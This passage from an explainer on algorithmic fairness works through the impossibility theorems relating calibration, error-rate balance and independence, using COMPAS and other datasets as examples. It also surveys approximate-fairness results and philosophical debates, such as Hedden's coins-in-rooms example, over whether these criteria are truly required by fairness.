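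The designer could instead keep the predictive value at 70 percent and the false positive rate at 7.5 percent in both groups. The identity then requires the true positive rate in Group 1 to be a quarter of the rate in Group 2. If the rule still catches 70 percent of Group 2's reoffenders, it can catch only 17.5 percent of Group 1's. Equalizing any two of the three rates makes the third differ between the groups.

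*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives two exceptions to the conflict that hold even when base rates differ. The first is a rule that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive rate is zero and its predictive value is 100 percent in every group, so it can also catch the same share of reoffenders in each, though it may miss many of them. The second is a rule that never flags anyone correctly, which nobody would want.

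### What the identity explains about COMPAS

Chouldechova found that ProPublica's data also showed similar predictive values but unequal error rates at stricter cut-offs. Some critics had argued that ProPublica set the bar for "higher risk" too low, but a large gap in error rates remained at the cut-off they preferred. Because the base rates differed, at 51 and 39 percent, the error rates had to differ wherever the predictive values were equal. Chouldechova notes that Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

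The identity does not show that the gap had to be as large as it was. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Dividing one group's version of the identity by the other's splits this ratio into three factors:

| Source of the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| Base rates, p / (1 − p) | 1.63 |
| True positive rates (72% and 52%) | 1.38 |
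| Predictive values (63% and 59%) | 0.85 |
| All three multiplied together | 1.91 |

If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and had the same predictive value for each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants widened the gap, and their slightly higher predictive value narrowed it. Northpointe was therefore right that a score that was unbiased in its sense could produce unequal error rates. But this does not justify a gap of any particular size, because a different score or cut-off might have made it smaller.

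Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in false positive rates could affect sentences under a hypothetical policy that gives everyone labeled high-risk a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. In ProPublica's data the gap is 21.4 percentage points, so if a high-risk label added 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not.

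### The theorem for risk scores

A yes-or-no label discards information, so a more detailed score might seem able to avoid the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it cannot. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. The average score of people who do not have the outcome is the same in both groups.
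3. The average score of people who do have the outcome is the same in both groups.

Conditions 2 and 3 require only the average scores to match, so they are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match. A proof that the averages cannot match therefore rules out separation too.

Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. By conditions 2 and 3, both groups have the same x and the same y. Calibration fixes the average score of each whole group. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them reoffend. Adding up over every score, a group's scores sum to the number of its members who reoffend, so its average score equals its base rate p. That average also combines y, for the share p who reoffend, with x, for everyone else:

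p = py + (1 − p)x

With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, this gives two equations:

0.5 = 0.5y + 0.5x

0.2 = 0.2y + 0.8x

Dividing each equation by its base rate gives 1 = y + x and 1 = y + 4x. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1.

The same result holds for any two different base rates, p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(y − x), so y − x = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 0 and y must be 1. These averages are possible only if the score is perfect, giving exactly 0 to everyone who does not reoffend and exactly 1 to everyone who does.

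The three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, a designer can always satisfy all three by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score is useless for telling people apart. A useful score may still violate the conditions. Suppose half of each group will reoffend, but the data contain no clues about the members of the first group, who all score 0.5. In the second group, the data are good enough to give half the members a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both sets of scores can be calibrated, but people who reoffend average 0.5 in the first group and 0.82 in the second. Unequal error rates can therefore come from unequal information as well as unequal base rates.

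The theorem covers every way of producing scores, including methods that use group membership, methods that ignore it, and methods that assign some scores at random. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the designer knows exactly what share of the people with any given set of characteristics will reoffend, so the conflict does not come from poor estimates. A larger sample of the same kind of data would not remove it, because the data would have to leave no uncertainty about whether each person will reoffend.

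The proof uses calibration only to show that each group's average score equals its base rate. Smola and Smola point out that the proof still works if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups, a result that Stewart and colleagues proved in 2024. A designer therefore cannot avoid the impossibility result by making everyone's score five points too high.

### Why each pair of criteria conflicts

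Similar reasoning shows that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) prove all three conflicts in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Smola and Smola state the exceptions more precisely.

Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when the groups have different base rates. Sufficiency means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and independence means that each score is equally common in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of those reoffending rates, weighted by how common each score is, so if both conditions held, the groups would have the same base rate. Suppose that in both groups, 70 percent of flagged people and 10 percent of unflagged people reoffend. If the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, the rule must flag two-thirds of the first group and one-sixth of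 the second, which violates independence. Even a perfect predictor violates it, because it flags 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

When base rates differ between groups, independence and separation can both hold only if the score has no predictive value. A rule flags a share of each group equal to FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate and TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the shares flagged differ by (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR). In the example where both groups have a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 30 percent, the rule flags 50 percent of Group 1 and 38 percent of Group 2. The difference disappears only when TPR equals FPR, meaning that the rule flags people who reoffend at the same rate as people who do not, as a lottery would.

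This conflict depends on the outcome having only two values. A bank might approve 90 percent of applicants who would repay on time, 50 percent of those who would repay late and 10 percent of those who would default, whichever group they belong to. Suppose these three types make up 20, 60 and 20 percent of one group, and 40, 20 and 40 percent of the other. The bank then approves half of each group, so it satisfies both independence and separation, and its decisions are still informative about repayment.

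Separation and sufficiency can hold together only if the score reveals the outcome with certainty. Replacing each score with the rate of reoffending among people with that score turns sufficiency into calibration. Because the replacement is the same for both groups, separation still holds, and so do the weaker conditions on average scores. The proof for risk scores then applies, so the new score must be perfect. The original score could be a label that is always wrong, because reversing it would predict the outcome perfectly.

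| Criteria | When both can hold despite unequal base rates |
|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | Never |
| Independence and separation | The score carries no information about the outcome (for outcomes with two values) |
| Separation and sufficiency | The score reveals the outcome with certainty |
| Separation and equal positive predictive values | The rule makes no false positives, or no true positives |

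The last row has a wider exception because equal positive predictive values are only half of what sufficiency requires for a yes-or-no label. If a rule flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each example group and nobody else, its positive predictive value is 100 percent in both groups. But 150 of the 650 unflagged people in Group 1 reoffend (23 percent), compared with 60 of 860 in Group 2 (7 percent), so sufficiency fails.

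### Assumptions

The theorems are only as general as their assumptions, and each one gives a way in which a real case might differ:

1. The groups have different base rates. If they do not, the criteria can all hold, though a particular score may still violate them.
2. Prediction is imperfect. This is true of nearly every decision about how people will behave. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, notes that Northpointe's own analysis put the accuracy of COMPAS at about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
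3. The recorded outcomes count as the truth. If arrest records overstate one group's offending, the theorems apply to arrests, but the base rates of actual offending might be equal.
4. The criteria must hold exactly. How much the groups' rates must differ in practice is a separate question.
5. The criteria apply to the same score or decision, and to the same people.

The fifth assumption is easy to overlook. A calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, as Reich and Vijaykumar showed in work that Raghavan describes. Suppose half of Group 1 scores 0.70 and half scores 0.30, while in Group 2, 380 of 1,000 people score about 0.37 and the rest score about 0.10. These scores can all be calibrated, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent. A court that detains everyone with a score above 0.33 would then have a true positive rate of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent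 in both groups. This does not contradict the theorems, because the scores violate conditions 2 and 3, and the detained people in Group 1 are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those in Group 2. But a court that accepts unequal predictive values could have both calibrated scores and equal error rates in detention.

Changing which people the criteria cover has a similar effect. Raghavan describes systems that decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the groups have equal base rates among the cases a system keeps, it may satisfy every criterion on those cases. The theorems still apply to all the cases, including the ones that people decide.

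### What the theorems leave open

Replacing software with human judgment does not avoid the conflict. A judge who sorts defendants by intuition also produces a confusion table, and the identity holds for that table too. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result applies equally to scores from an algorithm and from a system of human decision-makers. Faster computers would not help either, because, as Raghavan explains, the obstacle is mathematical, not computational. Judges and algorithms may still differ in fairness. One may make fewer mistakes than the other, or distribute them less unequally, and only evidence about their actual decisions can show which.

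The theorems also do not rank the criteria. The same algebra applies whether a designer gives up calibration to equalize error rates or accepts unequal error rates to keep calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend how to handle such conflicts, and Raghavan reports that no consensus had emerged by 2024. Anyone who cites the theorems to defend or criticize a calibrated score therefore needs a separate argument about which criterion matters more.

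Nor do the theorems prove that every decision is unfair. That conclusion needs an extra premise:

1. A fair decision rule must satisfy all of the conflicting criteria.
2. When base rates differ, no imperfect rule satisfies all of them.
3. Therefore, when base rates differ, every imperfect rule is unfair.

The theorems prove the second step, but the first is a moral claim. Chouldechova makes the same distinction when she describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 that calling the result an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Green explains that the popular phrase "impossibility of fairness" refers to an incompatibility between mathematical definitions. If fairness requires at most one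 of the criteria, a rule can violate the others without being unfair.

The theorems limit what a failed fairness test can show. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any risk score is open to a natural criticism of bias, and Raghavan adds that every algorithm would fail at least one test in a toolkit containing all of them. An auditor who reports only that a system failed one of the tests is therefore reporting something that was nearly certain in advance. The report would be more informative if it included which test the system failed, by how much, and whether a better system was available.

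### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

The best-known impossibility theorem comes from voting theory. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, giving no single person the power to dictate the result, and comparing any two options using only how people rank those two.

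Like the fairness criteria, Arrow's conditions each look reasonable alone, but nobody has to accept them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". Some scholars, following the political scientist William Riker, took the theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others replied that it is unreasonable to require a voting method to meet every condition. One can make the same reply to the claim that fairness is impossible.

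The theorems differ in when the conflict arises. Arrow's theorem requires a voting method to work for every possible set of rankings, so majority voting may still work in a particular electorate if its majority preferences don't form a cycle. The fairness theorems apply to every population with unequal base rates, so the conflict arises in each one unless prediction is perfect.

More information also helps more in voting than in prediction. If voters grade the options instead of only ranking them, some methods avoid Arrow's result. More information about defendants can improve predictions, but it removes the conflict between separation and sufficiency only if it removes all uncertainty. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) draws a similar contrast. It proves a conflict between measures of how much different groups benefit from scarce resources,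 and compares the result to Arrow's. Economists who study fair allocation have found workable rules by allowing more information than Arrow did, but the conflict between these measures remains.

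## How severe is the conflict when criteria need only hold approximately?

The impossibility theorems show that when base rates differ, an imperfect score must violate separation or sufficiency, but not by how much. Few people would object to false positive rates of 30 percent for one group and 30.1 percent for another. The conflict matters in practice only if the violations must be large, and that depends mainly on how far apart the base rates are and how accurate the score is.

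### A total that accuracy determines

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for the size of the violations. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that 70 percent of all the people who score 0.7 have the outcome when both groups are counted together. Such a score may still be miscalibrated within each group. The equation covers two kinds of violation:

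- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.
- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score.

Each difference has a weight, which is the share of the population it concerns multiplied by the two groups' shares of those people. For a yes-or-no outcome, with A = 1 for members of Group 1:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

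The mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², so it is zero when the score always equals the outcome. The term in brackets is Group 1's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who do not.

Take two groups of equal size with reoffending rates of 50 and 20 percent. Group 1 makes up 71 percent of the people who reoffend and 38 percent of those who do not, so the term in brackets is about 0.33. Three scores then give these totals:

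| Score | Mean squared error | Total | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0.35, the overall rate | 0.2275 | 0.075 | All miscalibration |
| Everyone gets their group's base rate | 0.205 | 0.068 | All imbalance |
| Everyone gets 0.9 or 0.1, calibrated in each group | 0.09 | 0.030 | All imbalance |

The first score is 0.35 for everyone, so there is no imbalance. But that score goes with a reoffending rate of 50 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other, and this difference of 0.3, multiplied by its weight of 0.25, gives 0.075. The second score is calibrated in each group, but members of Group 1 score 0.3 higher than members of Group 2 with the same outcome. The weights are 0.071 for people who reoffend and 0.154 for people who do not. They sum to 0.225, and 0.3 × 0.225 is about 0.068. The third score uses better information and more than halves the total. It gives 0.9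 to half of Group 1 and an eighth of Group 2, and 0.1 to everyone else.

The proof shows why accuracy has this effect. Group and outcome are associated, with a covariance of 0.075 in this example. Some of that association may remain among people with the same score, which is miscalibration, and some may appear as a link between group and score among people with the same outcome, which is imbalance. The score accounts for the rest by separating people who reoffend from people who do not. If d is the difference between the average scores of these two sets of people, miscalibration and imbalance add up to 0.075 × (1 − d). The value of d is 0 for the first score, about 0.1 for the second and 0.6 for the third. A perfect score has a d of 1 and leaves no violation, which is one of the two exceptions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

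Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for yes-or-no outcomes, because a more accurate score has a smaller total fairness violation. But a designer may still have to give up accuracy to reduce one particular violation. The terms in the total can also be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose that people who reoffend score 0.20 higher in Group 1 than in Group 2, while people who do not reoffend score about 0.09 lower in Group 1. The weighted imbalance is then zero, although the groups' scores differ for both outcomes. A regulator who worries about the largest single gap therefore needs to look at each term separately.

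The weights can also hide a problem that affects a small group. If Group 2 were 5 percent of the population instead of half, giving everyone the overall rate would produce a total of only 0.014, even though the groups' reoffending rates at that score would still be 30 percentage points apart.

### What happens when designers correct a score

The identity implies that a correction which leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another. Elzayn and Goldin tested corrections on four standard datasets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit applicants and customers of a Portuguese bank. They first trained four kinds of model with increasing numbers of input features. Total unfairness fell as accuracy rose, closely following the equation. That result mostly confirms that the equation holds when its terms are estimated from limited data.

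Their second experiment is more informative, because the equation does not determine how a given correction affects accuracy. They tried methods from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total. When they penalized a model more heavily for imbalance, imbalance fell but miscalibration grew.

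Penalizing imbalance only among people who had the outcome also reduced imbalance among everyone else in some datasets. In the COMPAS data, however, it reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who did not reoffend. A designer therefore cannot assume that correcting one kind of error will help with another, and has to measure both.

These results apply to two groups at a time and to scores that are calibrated overall. Elzayn and Goldin call the identity "descriptive rather than normative", since it does not determine which kind of violation is worse. A correction that increases the total violation could still be justified if it replaces a serious wrong with a minor one.

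### How often small tolerances are enough

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved in 2016 that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How close to perfect or equal they must be depends on the tolerance. Smola and Smola show that for a calibrated score, the gap between groups in average scores, either among people who reoffend or among people who do not, must be at least as large as the gap in base rates multiplied by the average size of the score's errors. If base rates are 12 points apart, as in ProPublica's data, and the score misses the outcome by 0.4 on average, that minimum is about 0.05. With base rates 2 points apart, it is less than 0.01.

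Greater accuracy reduces some of these conflicts, but not the one between independence and calibration. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the averages differ by 30 percentage points however accurate the predictions are, while independence requires them to be equal. Both criteria can therefore approximately hold only if the base rates are close.

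For yes-or-no labels, two groups with moderately different base rates can have nearly equal predictive values, true positive rates and false positive rates. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 percent. If the predictive value and true positive rate are both 70 percent in each group, the false positive rates are 30 and 20 percent. But if the predictive values are 72 and 68 percent and the true positive rates are 68 and 72 percent, the false positive rates are about 26 and 23 percent, so all three measures differ by less than five points. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the same predictive values and true positive rates would give false positive rates of about 26 and 8 percent.

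In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the mathematically possible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values for two groups, using steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when these measures had to be equal between groups and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible for base rates less than 20 points apart. Possible combinations were most common when base rates were near 50 percent, and more common at higher predictive values. The counts depend on the step size, so only the comparisons between them mean much.

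The researchers then looked for solutions in five real datasets: Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes survey and US census data. They defined 32 comparisons, such as exam results by sex or income by race. In each, they searched for a set of people to select, 30 percent of them wrongly, so that the ratio between groups on each of the three measures stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. They varied the number of people selected and found:

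- 15 comparisons had a solution for every number.
- 14 had a solution only for some numbers.
- 3 had none.

One of the failures compared rural and urban pupils on a German exam, where the base rates were 27 and 9 percent.

Elzayn and Goldin's identity helps to explain why higher predictive values made solutions more common, since better prediction leaves less unfairness to distribute. But Bell and colleagues used people's actual outcomes to choose whom to select, which a real predictor would not have. Their study therefore shows that acceptable selections exist, but they leave open whether a trained model can find them. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) worked on that problem, using a training method that reduces the larger of the separation and sufficiency violations.

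Some of the solutions are also less fair than they look. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of women and 45 percent of men had the condition, yet Bell and colleagues found solutions when they selected 5 to 10 percent of people. Chouldechova's identity implies that, to keep all three ratios within the limits, women with the condition can be at most about a quarter as likely to be selected as men with it. The false negative rates pass the test only because such a small programme misses most of the people who need it in both groups. Comparing the shares correctly selected, instead of the shares missed, would show a large disparity in the same decisions.

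Finer groups make the task harder, because the base rates of subgroups are at least as far apart as those of the larger groups they make up. In the US income data, the largest difference in base rates was 20 percentage points by race and 30 by race and sex together. Solutions existed for selecting 5 to 50 percent of people when groups were defined by race, but only 5 to 35 percent when they were defined by race and sex.

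### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error rate

A designer who insists on calibration could equalize one error rate across groups and let the other differ. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that this is often possible but has an undesirable consequence. They measured errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score that has the same average in both groups among people who do not reoffend must have different averages among people who do.

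If nobody can improve the score for the group with the larger error, the only way to equalize the errors is to make the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of that other group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the score calibrated. In the earlier example, where everyone scores 0.9 or 0.1, people who do not reoffend average 0.18 in Group 1 and about 0.11 in Group 2. Raising the second figure to 0.18 requires replacing the scores of 77 percent of Group 2 with 0.2. The average score of people who do reoffend then falls from 0.55 to 0.28 in Group 2 but stays at 0.82 in Group 1, so the gap between the groups doubles from 0.27 to 0.54.

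Pleiss and colleagues objected to their own method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it chooses at random whose information to use. They also proved that no other calibrated score could equalize the chosen error between the groups with fewer mistakes, so a different calibrated method would not remove the first objection.

On the COMPAS data, even this compromise failed. To match the average score of Black defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants would have needed a score worse than simply assigning each of them their group's base rate. In data on heart disease, by contrast, a weighted sum of the two errors was already almost equal for middle-aged and older patients, so the method changed little. Pleiss and colleagues recommended collecting more data or finding better features for the group with the larger errors. Unlike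 random replacement, better predictions help that group.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

A calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when this is possible with a single cut-off for everyone. In each group, flagged people must reoffend at a rate at or above the cut-off, and unflagged people at a rate below it.

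Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 50 percent, and the base rates are again 50 and 20 percent. In the second group, people who do not reoffend outnumber those who do by four to one. At least half of the flagged people there must reoffend, so the true positive rate must be at least four times the false positive rate. A true positive rate of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent would not meet this condition, but 70 and 15 percent would. More informative data makes such rates easier to reach in both groups, and so again makes the criteria easier to combine.

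Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the Broward County COMPAS scores in this way, using a cut-off of 0.54. The adjusted scores were calibrated, and the "high risk" labels had equal error rates for Black and white defendants. This is consistent with the failure Pleiss and colleagues reported on the COMPAS data, because they required equal average scores rather than equal error rates at one cut-off.

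A second test used a US household survey to predict who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The researchers imagined a lender who approves only people with a probability of about 0.9 or more, and equalized the approval rates of creditworthy people with more and less education:

| Method | Approved, more educated | Approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score from all the data | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
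| Calibrated score with equal approval rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalizing left the lender slightly worse off and meant that some creditworthy educated people did not get a loan. Leaving out sensitive data, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups.

The method leaves predictive values unequal, and it changes some people's scores at random. It also depends on the decision-maker using the expected cut-off, so a judge who uses her own may make the error rates unequal again. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can design a score for a range of cut-offs, but it is less accurate.

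### Numerical outcomes

Many systems predict an amount rather than a yes or no. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) gives the examples of credit card limits and insurance premiums. With such outcomes, an imperfect prediction can sometimes satisfy both separation and sufficiency even when the groups' average outcomes differ.

Elzayn and Goldin give an abstract example that can be applied to loans. Suppose the share of a loan that borrowers repay is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts either 25 or 75 percent. Group 1 makes up 10 percent of the borrowers in the lower half and 90 percent of those in the upper half, but within each half, group is unrelated to repayment. Group 1 therefore repays 70 percent on average and Group 2 repays 30 percent. In both groups, borrowers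 with the same prediction repay the predicted share on average. Any two borrowers who repay the same share also get the same prediction.

The example works because the actual outcome determines the prediction, but the prediction leaves a lot unknown about the outcome. With only two possible outcomes, a prediction determined by the outcome must either be the same for everyone or reveal the outcome exactly.

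In the general version of the identity, the total depends on whether one group is concentrated at the outcome levels where predictions are too high or too low. Errors at different levels can cancel, so the total can be zero even when predictions are imperfect. A more accurate model can have a larger total, although the mean squared error limits how large it can be.

This escape is narrow, because Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if a group's share of the population steadily rises or falls with the outcome and average predictions never change by more than the outcomes do. The lender's predictions break the second condition by jumping from 25 to 75 percent at the halfway point. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) also extends the conflict between separation and sufficiency beyond yes-or-no outcomes, provided that, roughly, every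 combination of group, score and outcome can occur. The loan example doesn't meet this condition, since nobody who repays 80 percent can get a prediction of 25 percent. Real predictions of income or repayment rarely follow such exact patterns, so numerical outcomes make the conflict avoidable in principle more often than in practice.

### Who decides how small is small enough?

Whether a system passes can depend on whether its assessors express the tolerance as a difference or a ratio. Bell and colleagues point out that false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 percent are within five percentage points of each other, although one is 20 times the other, so they used ratios in their experiments. Ratios can mislead too, as they did for the false negative rates in the diabetes data. Small samples are another difficulty, because a five-point gap in false positive rates may easily be due to chance if an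 auditor has records of only 100 people in each group who did not reoffend.

The right tolerance also depends on how an error affects people. Among 10,000 people who would not reoffend, a difference of five percentage points in the false positive rate means 500 more people are wrongly flagged. That may be acceptable if the flag leads to an offer of counselling, but it is hard to defend if it leads to jail and a better score is available. No theorem can determine what difference is acceptable, and Bell and colleagues' view that five points is reasonable in many settings is also a judgment.

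They advise choosing the tolerance before looking at the results, in consultation with stakeholders and experts on the subject. A company that chooses afterwards can almost always find a tolerance that its system meets. Consultation matters because a vendor gains from a loose standard, while the errors that standard allows harm the people whom the system wrongly flags or overlooks. In the United States, federal agencies set the four-fifths rule of thumb for selection rates in hiring, so employers did not choose their own threshold for that purpose. Without such a public rule, whoever builds or buys the system often chooses the tolerance.

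## Are the conflicting criteria really requirements of fairness?

A conflict between two fairness criteria is a moral problem only if fairness requires both. A single case of a fair system that fails a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. Philosophers have looked for such cases, and the best known is about coins.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines randomly giving each person a coin and assigning them to one of two rooms. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

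Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 land heads, and in room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms, but the algorithm's results differ:

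| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score if the coin landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score if the coin landed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The 0.69 is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125) / 10, and the 0.52 is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 10. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds. The other ten fail because the coins in one room are harder to predict, not because base rates are unequal. Most coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B is close to 0.5, so the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B.

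Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair to individuals, where unfairness means treating people worse because of their group. He also denies that failing one of them is a minor unfairness that something else outweighs, because he considers the coin algorithm perfectly fair. He thinks the argument would work equally well without coins, if a calibrated algorithm predicted loan defaults and someone then randomly divided the borrowers between two rooms.

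Calibration is the only criterion that the example does not rule out, but this does not prove that it is necessary for fairness. He accepts it for a separate reason, which is that a score should be equally good evidence about members of every group, and he notes that this may support only the weaker condition of sufficiency. He does not conclude that COMPAS is fair, or that a calibrated score always is. He accepts that failing the other criteria can be a warning sign, and that people can use a fair prediction unjustly.

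Even calibration can conflict with another popular requirement, that an algorithm should not use group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but we knew that each coin in room A had a bias of 0.1 and each coin in room B a bias of 0.3. The only way to give calibrated scores would be to judge people by their room. Hedden would be inclined to use the room rather than give up calibration.

### Are people like coins, and groups like rooms?

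Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept that the criteria are not necessary for every prediction, but doubt that this matters for machine learning. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens, so a model has to judge each defendant by what other people did. They think such predictions are sometimes justified, for example to prevent a greater harm, but that these predictions may have to meet fairness criteria that predictions about coins need not meet.

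In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher answers by changing the example so that a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and each coin's label comes from tosses of other coins in its batch. The predictions now depend on data about others, yet the algorithm seems as fair as before, even if society uses the coins as a lottery for scarce goods. So using other people's data does not by itself make the criteria binding. However, coins from one batch are interchangeable, whereas two defendants with the same age and record may differ in ways that the data miss, so a defendant who is safer than others with the same age and record has a complaint that no coin-holder has.

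Randomly splitting those 40 people into two rooms of 20 would also have only about a 1 in 138 billion chance of producing exactly this division. Small gaps in error rates would be common, but large ones would become rarer as the rooms grew. The example needs only to be possible, so its improbability does not refute it. But an inspector who found such a division would have good reason to suspect that the assignment was not random, and a large gap among thousands of real defendants is not due to chance in who belongs to which group.

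In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023), Loi, Herlitz and Heidari object that room membership has no social importance. On their view, fairness between groups concerns groups that shape how people treat one another in many areas of life, such as races or sexes. An algorithm that makes more mistakes about people born on odd dates may be fair, while one that makes more mistakes about Black people may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related arguments. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably reducing accuracy for others. David Grant points out that a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to prove it, because the available evidence, such as an address, mostly reflects the group's poverty.

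These replies limit what the coin case proves. It refutes the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but it does not test the claim that they must be equal between races.

Loi and his co-authors also hold that only decisions can be fair or unfair, so predictions about coins are the wrong test of fairness criteria. Hedden answers that the example would still contain no unfairness if people won or lost money according to their predictions. He adds that the harm of an error depends on how someone uses the prediction, so no fixed statistical criterion can track it. Clinton Castro devised a case, reported by Fleisher, that supports this second point with real social groups. A programme offers free anger-management counselling to defendants who are likely to commit violence while on bail. More men than women are likely to do so, and among defendants who would have stayed peaceful,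 the predictions flag a larger share of the men than of the women. Those men get free counselling, and it is hard to see whom this wrongs. Fairness therefore does not require equal false positive rates for every decision about men and women, but it might still require them when a false positive sends someone to jail.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher argues that calibration has counterexamples too. In one, a city wants to remove lead paint from houses, and Black homeowners are more likely than white homeowners to have it. Missing a house could poison a child, while treating a safe house costs little, so the city's system gives every house the highest score, 10. The score is not calibrated, because a 10 goes with a higher risk of lead for Black homeowners, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that a 10 here is an instruction to treat the house, not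 an estimate of risk. If the city also gave homeowners an estimate of how likely they were to have lead paint, they could fairly expect it to be equally reliable for everyone.

Calibration is also not enough for fairness. In a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, a bank that wants to exclude Black applicants scores everyone by postcode alone. Black and white applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated by race even though the bank designed it to discriminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu further objects that a score can be calibrated for Black and white people and still be miscalibrated for other groups to which the same people belong. An imperfect score cannot have the same meaning for every possible group.

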